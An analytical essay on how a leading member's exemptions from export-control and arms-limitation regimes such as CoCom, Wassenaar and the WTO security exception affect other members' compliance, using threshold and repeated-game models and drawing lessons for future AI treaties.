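# Unilateral carve-outs in technology-restriction agreements and their lessons for AI treaties

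## Restrictive agreements and the ways a member can exempt itself

Governments sometimes agree to withhold a technology from other countries, or to limit how much of it they build and use themselves. During the Cold War the United States and its allies withheld a long list of goods from the Soviet bloc. Since the 1970s groups of supplier states have coordinated their exports of nuclear, chemical and missile technology, and arms control treaties have capped or banned weapons that their parties could otherwise make. A restrictive regime is any standing arrangement of this sort, binding or informal. Most have a leading member, the state whose supply, technology or power the agreement most depends on. Since 1945 that has usually been the United States.

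The leading member of an agreement sometimes grants itself, or a partner it favours, a carve-out, which is an exemption from a rule it asks every other member to follow. The other members may continue to comply, claim exemptions of their own, or leave, and the agreement's future depends on which they choose. An agreement to limit artificial intelligence would face the same problem, since a few states hold most of the advanced chips and leading laboratories.

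### The main regimes

A plurilateral agreement is made by a limited group of states rather than nearly all of them. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023), a report for the US Congress, uses the word more narrowly, for closed groups of like-minded states, and calls a regime multilateral if any state may apply to join. The broader sense suits a comparison of carve-outs better, because even the regimes open to applications have fewer than fifty members and admit a new one only if all existing members agree.

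The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) was a closed group that began work in 1950 and eventually had seventeen members, made up of most of NATO plus Japan and Australia. They kept common lists of nuclear, military and industrial goods to withhold from communist countries, according to *Multilateral export controls*, a paper from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank. They kept the committee secret until 1953, when US officials disclosed it because Congress was complaining that the allies were not doing their share. The members dissolved it in 1994.

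Today's regimes cover types of goods and do not formally target any country. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) dates from 1975, the year after India's first nuclear test, and has 48 members, including Russia and China. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the G7 countries formed in 1987, has 35 members and covers missiles and drones that could carry weapons of mass destruction. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996. Its 42 members coordinate exports of conventional arms and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The members include Russia, the country that CoCom existed to contain. The Australia Group covers chemical and biological materials.

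All of these regimes are informal. None rests on a treaty, and Casey reports that no US coordination of export controls, past or present, has involved a legally binding international commitment. Members of each regime change its shared texts only by consensus. In the MTCR, for example, all members must agree to add or remove an item on the control list, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. But members take no licensing decisions together, and each applies the common guidelines through its own law, according to the MTCR's *Who are we and what do we do?*. Wassenaar members report certain transfers and refusals to one another, but compliance with the lists is voluntary. A single member can therefore block a tighter list and can also grant a licence that all the others oppose. CoCom was stricter about sales, since a member had to ask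 the others before shipping a listed good.

### Denial and self-restraint

CoCom and its successors are denial agreements, in which members withhold a technology from outsiders. In a self-restraint agreement, members limit their own use or development of a technology, as the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention do by giving up chemical weapons. For AI, a promise not to sell advanced chips to a given country would be denial, and a promise not to train models above a certain size would be self-restraint.

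An exemption does different damage in denial agreements and self-restraint agreements. A denial agreement is meant to keep a technology from an outsider. If one capable supplier is exempt and sells the outsider enough of it, the other members have given up sales without achieving that aim. If the exempt supplier sells little, or sells something inferior, the agreement keeps most of its value. In a self-restraint agreement, an exemption shifts the balance among the members. The exempt state acquires a capability that the others have renounced, and it may be the state they were worried about.

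A member has more to gain from claiming an exemption when the other members comply. Suppose four countries make a machine tool and each could sell 25 a year to an embargoed buyer. If all four refuse, the buyer gets none. If three refuse, the fourth can sell up to 100, probably at a better price because the buyer has no other supplier. That country keeps all the revenue, while all four face the danger from a better-equipped buyer. Casey adds that, in the longer term, customers come to regard a country that often withholds goods as an unreliable supplier, and buyers in restricted countries build their own industries. The US Department of Defense concluded in 2007 that strict American controls had encouraged foreign space industries in this way, many of them in allied countries, though some analysts dispute the finding.

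A survey of the literature in 2000 put the direct annual loss from US export controls at between 0.007 and 0.2 per cent of GDP, with the longer-term effects much less certain. These losses are modest for a whole economy, which suggests that the pressure for exemptions comes mainly from the firms and ministries concerned. In a self-restraint agreement, the main gain from an exemption is the capability itself, which is worth most when rivals have given it up. A state with no wish to get ahead may still want an exemption as insurance against a rival that is building the capability in secret.

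### Seven kinds of carve-out

States can gain an exemption from a common rule in at least seven ways. The differences that matter to the other members are who decides, who benefits, whether the member discloses the exemption, and whether others can claim the same one.

| Kind | Who decides | Who benefits | Disclosed? | Can other members claim the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception by consent | The members, case by case | One exporter and its customer | To members, seldom to the public | Yes, through the same procedure |
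| Waiver | The members together | A named country or activity, and whoever trades with it | Usually | Members can use it; other buyers cannot |
| Reinterpretation | The member alone | Its own exporters or programmes | Usually, since firms need to know | Yes, by adopting the same reading |
| Treaty reservation | The joining state, subject to objections | The joining state | Yes, in writing | Only in dealings with that state |
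| Self-judging security exception | The member alone, within whatever review exists | The member | Often only after a complaint | Yes in law, less so in practice |
| Non-enforcement | The member alone, by doing nothing | Firms that ignore the rule | Rarely | Not openly |
| Withdrawal | The member alone, usually with notice | The departing state | Yes | Yes |

An exception by consent is a one-time release that the other members approve under an agreed procedure, as CoCom's members did for individual shipments. A waiver is a standing release for a named country or activity, such as the one NSG members granted in 2008 for nuclear trade with India. Under a consensus rule, any member can veto either one, at least formally.

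A member can exempt itself by reinterpreting an agreement, announcing that the unchanged text permits something the member previously treated as restricted. In July 2020 the United States declared that it would no longer apply the MTCR's strictest category to drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres per hour, which eased exports of the Predator and the Reaper. Loose wording makes reinterpretation easier. Under the MTCR guidelines, for example, members exercise restraint and consider each transfer case by case, and "restraint" can be read in many ways.

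Non-enforcement is the least visible way for a member to exempt itself. The government keeps the rule but does not apply it to its own firms, or approves licences that it used to refuse. Outsiders have trouble distinguishing this policy from the failures of an overstretched customs service. A self-judging security exception, by contrast, is written into the agreement, and the state that invokes it decides whether its conditions are met. Treaty law sets rules for reservations and withdrawals.

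An inequality written into a treaty differs from a unilateral carve-out, which changes the bargain for states that have already joined. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons, while all other parties renounce them. This is a very large privilege, but it is part of the common rule, and every state could read the terms before joining.

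A member that is stricter than the common rule is not exempting itself either. Svetlicinii and Su (2024), in *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT*, count around 2,800 items on the US control lists, about 1,000 more than the international regimes cover. A government with stricter controls gives up sales that its partners can still make. But researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, argued during the 2026 G7 summit that US and Chinese controls imposed outside the regimes and used as bargaining chips erode the trust that cooperation needs. A remedy for exemptions would not address this problem, which comes from overreach.

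### What treaty law offers the other members

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the general rules. It defines a reservation as a unilateral statement by which a state, on signing or joining a treaty, excludes or modifies the legal effect of certain provisions for itself. A state may not make a reservation that the treaty prohibits or that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Other parties can object to a reservation, and a party that does not object within twelve months is taken to have accepted it. Small restrictive treaties may face a stricter rule. If few states negotiated the text, and each agreed to it on condition that all would apply the whole of it, every party must accept a reservation (Article 20).

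Reservations are also reciprocal. If state A reserves out of a clause, Article 21 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties relaxes that clause to the same extent for state B in its dealings with A. This is a fair remedy for tariffs or extradition, but it is nearly useless in a denial agreement, because B's promises to C and D still bar it from selling to the embargoed country.

Article 60 covers material breach, which means an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. The other parties may suspend or end the treaty if they agree unanimously. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any party may also suspend its own performance if the treaty is one where a material breach by one state radically changes every party's position. Arms limits fit that description well, because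 a state that keeps to a ceiling while another party exceeds it is in a new and worse position. Embargoes are a less clear case, because a large sale by one supplier can make the others' abstention pointless but a small sale does not.

All of this depends on a breach, and most carve-outs are not breaches, or not admitted ones. A waiver that the members approved is lawful, as is the use of a security exception in the text, and a government that reinterprets a clause will insist that it is complying. Objectors have some legal protection against a lone reinterpretation, because under Article 31 later practice counts towards a treaty's meaning only if it establishes the agreement of the parties. But they cannot wait too long, because under Article 45 a state that knows the facts and acquiesces by its conduct loses the right to rely on the breach.

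The other members could instead try to plead that circumstances have changed, but Article 62 sets a high bar. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed. A member might well show that it joined only because the leading member was taking part. The last condition is harder to meet, because the others' duties are usually as large as before the leading member exempted itself, though less useful.

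The remaining option is to withdraw, which a state may do on the terms the treaty sets. If the treaty has none, the state may leave only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give twelve months' notice. Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it must normally leave the whole treaty, so a government that dislikes one clause has a reason to look for a carve-out instead.

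### How far can a state judge its own exception?

The best-documented dispute over a self-judging clause comes from trade law. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), part of the World Trade Organization (WTO) rulebook, commits members to open trade, but Article XXI lets them depart from it for security reasons. A member may take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to fissionable materials, relates to arms traffic or supplies for a military establishment, or is taken in time of war or another emergency in international relations. The dispute is about how much of this the words "which it considers" leave to the member's own judgment.

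In 2016, Ukraine complained to the WTO that Russia was blocking or diverting Ukrainian goods on their way to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Russia invoked Article XXI and denied that the panel could review the matter. The United States, a third party in the case, took a similar view. The panel in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019) disagreed. It reasoned that the three situations are meant to limit the exception, which they could not do if a state could declare them at will. Panels, rather than the state invoking the exception, therefore decide whether a war or emergency exists. The panel defined an emergency as open or latent armed conflict, or heightened tension, crisis or general instability in or around a state. It did not consider ordinary political and economic disputes sufficient.

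Within those limits, the exception is partly self-judging. The member defines its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and explain them more fully the further the situation is from war. Its measures must be at least plausible as protection for those interests, but the member alone decides whether they are necessary. Russia met these conditions because the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict with Ukraine by the end of 2016, and the restrictions concerned the border between the two countries.

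The panel also reviewed the 1947 drafting history. A Dutch delegate had worried that the exception left a big loophole, and the American delegate replied that too wide an exception "would permit anything under the sun". Some members of the US delegation had wanted each state to interpret the clause for itself, but they lost the vote. One opponent thought it would be better to abandon the charter than to include such a provision.

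The US position is now close to that of the side that lost. When a panel ruled against US steel and aluminium tariffs in 2022, the Biden administration rejected the ruling and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could not act because the United States had blocked the appointment of its judges (*The 2022 U.S. Steel/Aluminum Tariff Ruling*, 2023). In March 2026 the United States asked members to agree on an authoritative interpretation of the security exception (*Further Perspectives on WTO Reform*, 2026). Each member would decide for itself whether its action is necessary and whether one of the exception's three situations exists, and a panel would only note that the member had invoked the exception. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), a post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, compares this with a proposal from December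 2024. Under the earlier proposal, injured members could bring a "non-violation" complaint, which seeks rebalancing for lost benefits without any finding of breach. It is unclear whether the current administration still accepts that remedy.

On paper, every member could use a fully self-judging clause. Naidu (2026), in *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform*, written for the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, objects that most developing countries could not use it in practice. The same doubt applies to any exemption that others can claim only if they are strong enough to withstand the reaction.

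Export controls on AI chips may bring the next test. China complained to the WTO in December 2022 about US controls on advanced semiconductors. Svetlicinii and Su argue that peacetime controls should be judged under the clause on supplies for a military establishment, which would require the United States to show that the chips are traded for military use. No panel had applied that clause when they wrote.

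### Why little of this reaches the informal regimes

The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. The NSG, the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement rest instead on political commitments, so their members have no treaty to make reservations to, cannot commit a material breach in the legal sense, and do not have to give a year's notice before leaving. This makes it easy for the leading member to exempt itself and equally easy for the others to do the same. Domestic law restores some of the rigidity of a treaty. The European Union, as SIPRI notes, has written the regimes' lists into its own legislation, so a European exporter must comply even if other members relax their controls.

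GATT applies to WTO members' export controls, but members use it to challenge restrictions on trade. A carve-out from a denial agreement allows more trade, so a member that feels cheated by one has little basis for a WTO complaint.

### What counts as erosion

Erosion is a measurable fall in the *other* members' compliance. The leading member's own exemption does not count, however large it is, or the claim that carve-outs cause erosion would be true by definition. It shows in five ways:

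- Members request, or grant themselves, more exceptions.
- Violations become more frequent.
- Members loosen the rule, for example by striking items off a control list or raising a technical threshold.
- Members refuse to tighten the rule when technology has moved on.
- Members leave, formally or by no longer taking part.

None of these is proof on its own. Requests for exceptions also rise when a list is out of date and covers goods anyone can buy. Recorded violations also rise when investigators get better at finding them.

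Loosening a restriction is easy to confuse with refusing to tighten it. Loosening changes the rule, so an observer can date the change and compare the two versions of the text. Refusing to tighten leaves the rule unchanged while new products appear that it doesn't cover, so a list of controlled chips that has not been updated for five years restricts less each year. Attributing a refusal to a carve-out requires showing that the member would otherwise have agreed to the stricter rule.

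Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have failed to adopt several major additions to its control lists since 2022. SIPRI attributes much of the blockage to Russian vetoes, which followed the invasion of Ukraine and can be explained without an exemption by the leading member. Members still discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing there. Several later adopted them nationally, and controls in many member states became stricter even though the common list did not change.

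## How one member's exception can change what the others do

The argument against carve-outs is that by exempting itself, the leading member causes the other members to comply less than they otherwise would. This argument depends on several assumptions, and each is open to a serious objection.

### The argument and its weak points

One member's exception can change what the other members, or followers, do only if they comply at least partly because the leading member does. Economists would expect them to, because denying a technology is a public good that benefits every member whether or not it helped, so members hold back only while they expect the others to. But some governments may have sufficient reasons of their own. Aklin and Mildenberger, in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, argue that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do, with or without a treaty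 against free-riding. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, dispute this argument, which depends on whether free-riding would make governments copy one another and do nothing without a treaty. In export control, a follower may also comply because the leading member would otherwise punish its firms, and an exemption for American exporters does not release a foreign company from American penalties.

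The exemption must also make compliance less beneficial or more burdensome for the followers. Many exemptions are too small to do that. Others may be needed to keep the leading member in, and if it would have left without one, the right comparison is with an agreement that has no leading member. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno's study of CoCom and the current chip controls, describes a similar bargain in the waivers that let Taiwanese and South Korean firms keep supplying their factories in China. In their view, Washington put the coalition's solidarity ahead of the embargo's effectiveness. Those waivers went to followers, but followers could likewise accept a less effective agreement to keep a leader.

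An exemption can change what other members do only if they know about it and see it as a change in the bargain. Non-enforcement can stay hidden for years. A government that discloses an exemption normally gives a reason, and members who accept it may think the rule is working as it should.

For one member's exception to spread, a dissatisfied follower must also respond by loosening its own controls. It could instead protest, demand compensation, retaliate in another field, or try to make up the difference. The theory of public goods gives some support to the idea that it would make up the difference. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser 1966) describes two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which share the benefits of the defence either one buys. In the simplest version, Big Atlantis buys all of it and Little Atlantis buys none, since Little Atlantis already has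 more than it would have bought alone. NATO budgets roughly fitted the pattern in 1964, when the United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence and Luxembourg spent 1.7 per cent. By the same logic, a follower has reason to do more when the leader does less. This works for defence because contributions add up, so German divisions can replace American ones. Export controls are different, because a German refusal to sell machine tools cannot make up for American tools that have already arrived.

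When one member responds to an exception by loosening its own controls, the erosion spreads further only if other members do the same. Whether they do depends on how much the members differ in what they will tolerate.

### Five channels

A carve-out can affect the other members through at least five channels, which often operate together but leave different evidence.

The simplest reason for a follower to loosen its controls is futility. Once the buyer has the technology from the leading member, a follower's refusal to sell it achieves nothing. A follower acting for this reason can be expected to loosen controls only on that item and close substitutes, and only for that buyer. Its response should also depend on how much of the technology the buyer has obtained and how good it is. A follower that loosens its controls before the leader's goods arrive, or after the leader has sold only an inferior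 version, probably has some other motive.

An exception can spread through competition between firms. A company that sees a rival fill an order it turned down loses the revenue, and perhaps the customer for good, so it presses its government for the same freedom. If this is happening, we would expect the affected firms to lobby and controls to loosen in the product lines where they compete with the leader's exporters, even if the embargo is still mostly working. Lind and Mastanduno report that Toshiba Machine, which later sold the Soviet Union milling machines used for submarine propellers, had refused earlier approaches and reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. This could be explained equally well by futility, since refusing would achieve little if the Soviet Union could buy the equipment elsewhere. France was also a follower, so the episode is evidence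 that sales spread among followers, but only weak evidence about the effect of an American exemption.

Reciprocity concerns fairness. Followers that accepted a sacrifice because the leader was sharing it may withdraw part of theirs when the leader stops, even if doing so hurts them. The response can involve different goods from those the leader exempted. In 1982, when American sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline were causing job losses in Britain, the British were also angry that the United States was still selling wheat to the Soviet Union. If reciprocity is at work, the size of the response should depend more on the perceived unfairness than on the amount leaked, and followers should tighten their restrictions again if the leader gives up its exemption or pays compensation.

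The experimental evidence on this is mixed. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran three experiments in ten major carbon-emitting countries. They found that one government's unconditional pledges raised public support for ambitious policy in other countries, but promises to act if others acted did not. However, the experiments tested pledges to do more, and the public may react differently when a partner does less. Trade ministries may also react differently from the public.

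Precedent makes it easier to ask for an exemption. Once the leading member has obtained one, others can ask on the same grounds, and the leader will find it awkward to refuse. According to Lind and Mastanduno, other CoCom members requested more exceptions as Washington requested more of its own. The distinctive sign of precedent is that followers copy the leader's legal argument, technical threshold or category of exemption, sometimes for an entirely different buyer. This can happen even if the leader's exemption produced hardly any sales. Internal records from before the decision are much better evidence than public statements, because a government that meant to sell anyway will cite the leader's example as an excuse.

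A leading member that exempts itself can also lose leverage. The leader is usually the one persuading others to join, tighten or enforce the agreement, and its requests carry more weight when it visibly bears the policy's costs itself. Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, examined 99 cases of economic sanctions since 1945 and found that costly measures coincided with high levels of international cooperation. Martin argues that a leading state would embarrass itself by backing down after publicly bearing costs, so its partners believe its threats and promises. A leader that spares its own exporters presumably sends a weaker signal. But leaders may accept high costs mainly in causes their partners already support, and Martin notes that the data omit cases where no state took the lead and nobody imposed sanctions. If the leader has lost leverage, followers will keep their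 existing commitments but refuse new requests or ask for compensation.

### A worked example

A small repeated game shows how much a carve-out can change a follower's decision. The numbers are illustrative.

Suppose one leader holds 40 per cent of the world supply of a technology and four followers hold 15 per cent each. In every period, each member decides whether to sell to an embargoed buyer. Full denial is worth 10 per period to each member, and a follower that sells earns 3. If a follower sells, every member sells from the next period on, so denial is worth nothing and each follower earns only 3. The leader's carve-out does not set off this collapse by itself, because followers know about it and expect it to last.

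Let *d* be the weight a member gives to the next period relative to this one, from 0 if it cares only about the present to 1 if it values both periods equally. The lower the *d* at which complying is still worthwhile, the more robust the agreement.

In Case A, the benefit of denial falls in proportion to leakage, the share of world supply that reaches the buyer. With no carve-out, a follower that complies gets 10 in every period. If it cheats, 15 per cent leaks, so in that period it gets 8.5 from the weakened embargo and 3 from its sales, or 11.5 in all, and 3 in every later period. Complying pays if

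10 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 11.5 + 3*d* / (1 − *d*),

which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1.5 / 8.5, or about 0.18.

If the leader sells half its supply, a fifth of world supply leaks before any follower acts. Complying is then worth 8 a period, while cheating is worth 9.5 at first and 3 a period afterwards, so the minimum *d* rises to 1.5 / 6.5, or 0.23. If the leader sells everything, complying is worth 6 and cheating 7.5, and the minimum is 1.5 / 4.5, or 0.33. The immediate gain from cheating stays at 1.5, but the later loss falls from 7 a period with no carve-out to 5 when the leader sells half its supply and 3 when it sells everything.

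In Case B, denial works fully if less than 30 per cent leaks and fails completely at 30 per cent or more. This might describe a buyer that needs a minimum number of machines to start a production line. With no carve-out, a member that cheats alone does the embargo no harm, so it gets 10 plus 3 in the first period and 3 in each later period. The minimum *d* is 0.3, higher than in Case A because cheating does no damage at first.

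If the leader sells half its supply in Case B, leakage is 20 per cent and the embargo still works. If one follower also sold, leakage would rise to 35 per cent and the embargo would fail. Complying is now worth 10 to each follower and selling is worth 3, in the same period, so followers comply without any threat of punishment. If the leader sells everything, leakage is already 40 per cent and the embargo has failed. Complying is then worth nothing and selling is still worth 3, so followers sell whatever the value of *d*.

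| Leader sells | Case A: comply / cheat, first period | Case A: minimum *d* | Case B: comply / cheat, first period | Case B: minimum *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 / 11.5 | 0.18 | 10 / 13 | 0.30 |
| Half its supply | 8 / 9.5 | 0.23 | 10 / 3 | None needed |
| All its supply | 6 / 7.5 | 0.33 | 0 / 3 | None is enough |

Whether a carve-out weakens, strengthens or ends compliance therefore depends on the shape of the benefit. In Case A, each extra sale by the leader weakens the followers' compliance a little more. In Case B, the leader's sales have no effect on the followers below 15 per cent of world supply. Between 15 and 30 per cent, they make the followers comply more carefully, and at 30 per cent the followers stop complying.

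In the middle range of Case B, the embargo is fragile. Each follower holds back only because it expects the other three to do the same. If one sells by mistake, or because a minister owes a favour to a manufacturer, the embargo fails and the others have no reason to continue. Without the leader's carve-out, the embargo would have survived a single lapse.

How easily a government meets the minimum of 0.33 depends on how long the others take to discover cheating and react, since that is the length of a period here. If they took a year, the minimum would be easy to meet, because few governments care three times as much about this year as next. A government that values each year at 80 per cent of the one before is better off complying in Case A if the others would discover cheating and react within just under eight years when there is no carve-out, or just under five when the leader sells everything.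 Carve-outs are therefore more dangerous in a regime that is slow to catch violations.

Self-restraint agreements can be less forgiving of exceptions. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider two states deciding whether to race towards AGI, meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task. On their account, advocates of racing assume payoffs of 3 each if neither state races, 2 each if both do, and 4 for a lone racer, whose rival gets 0. With these payoffs, racing is better whatever the other state does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is more dangerous, and victory less decisive, than its advocates believe, so they lower the payoffs to 1 each for mutual racing and 3 for racing alone. Racing alone then brings no more than mutual restraint, so a state that trusts its rival not to race has no reason to race itself.

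They intend only the order of the payoffs to matter, but that order is enough to show what a carve-out would do. Under both sets of payoffs, a state whose rival is already racing gets 0 by holding back and more by racing too. If the leading party to a two-party agreement exempted itself so broadly that it was in effect racing, the other would stop complying at once, as in Case B when the leader sells everything.

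### Why similar agreements can react differently

The four followers in the example are identical, so they all comply or all sell. Real members tolerate different amounts of leakage, and small differences can decide the result. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives the classic demonstration. A person's threshold is the share of the group that must act before that person joins in. In a square of 100 people, one will riot even if nobody else does, one needs to see one other rioter, one needs to see two, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, which sets off the second, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person who needed to see one other rioter is replaced by someone who needs to see two, the first person breaks a window and nobody joins in.

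Granovetter found a similar jump in a less contrived crowd of 100 people, whose thresholds were normally distributed with a mean of 25. About six people riot when the standard deviation is just under 12.2, and nearly all do when it is slightly above.

The same thing can happen in a denial agreement. Suppose the four followers begin selling when leakage reaches 10, 25, 40 and 55 per cent respectively. The leader sells half its supply, so 20 per cent leaks. The follower with the 10 per cent threshold then starts selling, which raises leakage to 35 per cent and sets off the next, and so on until all four are selling. If the most sensitive follower had a threshold of 25 instead, nobody would move. An observer comparing the two agreements would probably conclude that one had loyal members and the other did not, although only one follower's threshold differed. Granovetter warned against inferring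 individual dispositions from collective outcomes in this way. Because one member's threshold can decide the outcome, a carve-out that passed without incident is also weak evidence that the next one will.

The leader's behaviour may influence other members more than its share of supply would suggest. In one version of his threshold model, Granovetter gave a friend's behaviour twice the weight of a stranger's, and followers may similarly give more weight to what the United States does than to what Portugal does.

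Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the model and found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to such differences, and so more predictable. Someone who acts without a good reason can, for example, bridge a gap that would otherwise have stopped the cascade. Governments also act this way, as when they grant an export licence because of a local election or a clerk's error. So an agreement with a gap in its members' thresholds may be less safe over a long period than it appears.

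Granovetter asked where a process ends if it starts with nobody acting. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* contrasts this with the economist Thomas Schelling's search for all the outcomes at which behaviour could settle, of which there may be several. Case B has more than one such outcome. If all four followers are selling when the leader gives up its exemption completely, leakage is still 60 per cent. A follower that stops selling on its own loses its 3 and achieves nothing, because the embargo works again only if at least three stop together. Ending a carve-out may therefore not undo its effects.

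### What the example leaves out

The game models futility directly, because the carve-out lowers the value of complying. It leaves out reciprocity, precedent and lost leverage, so it probably understates how strongly a government that feels cheated would react. It also leaves out the leader's motives. In reality, the leader considers the followers' likely reaction when choosing how much to exempt. The members can also negotiate, compensate one another, or punish a cheat without abandoning the whole agreement.

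Competition affects this calculation only through the 3 that a follower earns by selling, which a carve-out could raise or lower. Selling is worth more if the follower would otherwise lose a customer permanently. Raising the figure from 3 to 4 increases the minimum *d* in Case A, with the leader selling half, from 0.23 to 0.38. But a follower that breaks a complete embargo is the buyer's only supplier, while one that joins the leader has to share the market. In the textbook case of two identical producers and a straight-line demand curve, each earns four-ninths of what a monopolist would. That would cut the 3 to about 1.3, less than the 1.5 a follower loses in Case A by weakening the embargo. The follower would then comply without any threat, and the carve-out would have strengthened the agreement. The effect of a carve-out therefore depends as much on how firms compete in the particular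 market as on the size of the exemption.

Finally, all members in the game know how much is leaking and whether the benefit looks like Case A or Case B. Real governments argue about both, and those with something to sell tend to believe that the embargo has already failed.

### Rival explanations

An agreement may erode after a carve-out for unrelated reasons. Lind and Mastanduno themselves put more weight on other causes of CoCom's troubles, including growing control lists and members' differing views of the threat. In every case, four other explanations need to be ruled out before attributing erosion to the carve-out.

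Followers may relax their controls because the target seems less dangerous, and the leader may exempt itself for the same reason. Détente in the 1970s could explain both the American and the allied requests for exceptions. The effect of a changed threat can be large. If full denial in Case A were worth only 6 to each member, the minimum *d* would be 0.41 with no carve-out, higher than the 0.33 it reaches when the leader sells everything. If the threat has changed, followers should loosen controls on all goods, including those the leader still withholds.

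Members may loosen their controls because the buyer has become a larger market. Trade with the Warsaw Pact was never more than about 10 per cent of the CoCom countries' total, whereas China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. If market growth is the cause, the members with the most to sell would loosen first, and their timing would follow the buyer's purchases regardless of what the leader does.

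The leading member's leverage may have declined because other states have learned to make the technology. This differs from losing leverage by exempting itself, because the leader now lacks the means to press others even if it sets a good example. Strict controls can speed the decline, and may have done so in the space industry. According to Lind and Mastanduno, US firms' share of the world satellite market fell from 63 to 41 per cent between 1998 and 2005. This explanation is more likely if the leader's share of supply began to fall before the carve-out, or if other states also defy the leader on unrelated matters.

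The rule may already have been outdated. In the 1980s, for example, the US Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. When a rule is that outdated, the leader's exemption and the followers' requests are both sensible, and loosening the rule does no harm. A rule counts as outdated if suppliers outside the agreement were selling the item before the carve-out.

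Dates alone rarely separate these explanations from the five channels, because a leader tends to exempt itself just when the threat is fading or the market is growing. Comparing how different followers respond is more informative. Members that compete directly with the leader's exporters should react more strongly to a carve-out than members that sell something else, even though both face the same threat. If both groups loosen their controls at the same rate, competition is unlikely to be the cause.

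## Exceptions by consent: CoCom, 1950 to 1994

The United States, CoCom's leading member, was at first also its strictest. In the 1950s it refused all trade with China while its allies used exceptions to sell there. By the early 1970s it was requesting more exceptions than any other member. If a leader's exemptions loosen the other members' controls, those controls should have been looser in the second period than in the first.

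### How a member obtained an exception

CoCom's industrial list, which caused most of the arguments, sorted dual-use goods such as computers and jet engines into three grades. Members embargoed the goods in the strictest grade and sold those in the middle grade only up to a fixed quantity. They could sell the rest if they watched how the buyer used them and reported the sale. A member that wanted to sell an embargoed good, or to exceed a quantity limit, needed an exception.

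*Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes how CoCom handled requests for exceptions. A firm applied to its own government. If the government supported the sale, it put the request to the other members, whose delegates met in Paris once a week. Approval had to be unanimous. The rules called for a decision within 18 days. If the members had not decided by then, the case came back automatically two weeks later, after which the requesting member could extend it a week at a time. American reviewers considered the item's technical specifications, the buyer, the declared use, and whether the buyer could get the same thing outside CoCom.

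A CoCom refusal was not legally binding, so a government could declare a "national interest exception" and make the sale anyway. A State Department official told OTA that members had done this about 12 times in 30 years. That count understates how often members acted on their own, because governments kept many difficult cases out of the committee. When Britain first proposed selling Harrier jets to China, for example, it approached the other governments directly.

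The United States was the slowest to answer. Officials from five departments, advised by the CIA, reviewed each request and passed any disagreement up to two higher committees. Congress's auditors studied 76 requests from 1977 and found that the United States reserved its opinion on more of them, and for longer, than other members did. Some American officials involved did not know there was a deadline. Foreign exporters suspected that Washington was holding up their sales to help American competitors.

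### The stricter list for China, 1952 to 1957

In 1952, during the Korean War, the members adopted tighter controls on China than on the Soviet Union and set up a sister committee, ChinCom, to run them. The gap, known as the China differential, widened in 1954, when CoCom cut the list for the Soviet bloc from 265 items to 170 but left the extra controls on China in place. The United States went further than the common rule and banned all trade with China until 1971.

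The allies soon began using exceptions to get around the differential. Kalijarvi (1957), in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs*, told the Secretary of State that exceptions for embargoed shipments to China had grown from $3 million in 1954 to $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956. The 1956 total equaled nearly two-fifths of China's recorded imports from ChinCom members that year.

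Many of these exceptions did not need anyone's consent, which gave members little reason to hold back. According to the CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957), ChinCom had two exceptions procedures. One required a member to consult the others before shipping and to justify the sale. The other covered the special China list and a few other items, and only required a member to notify the committee afterwards. Members used the notification procedure most freely in the second half of 1956, when the total jumped, and they also interpreted the rules more liberally.

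Britain, Japan, France and West Germany had trading interests in China, and together with Norway, Denmark and Portugal they also objected in principle to the "China differential", the practice of controlling exports to China differently from those to the Soviet Union. The US National Security Council was already discussing a British decision to cut its China controls unilaterally in December 1955, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. In January 1957 Washington asked the allies to tighten controls generally, but most of them pressed for looser controls on China. On 7 May France proposed ending the differential within a year. The same day, the United States offered to drop many items from the controls if members tightened controls on the rest. Neither proposal won unanimous support. The United States and a majority of members accepted a compromise offered on 21 May,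 but Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected it. Britain then abandoned the differential on its own, and the others followed.

The controls eroded although the leading member had not exempted itself from any of them. Followers can therefore loosen their controls even when the leader bears more of the cost than they do.

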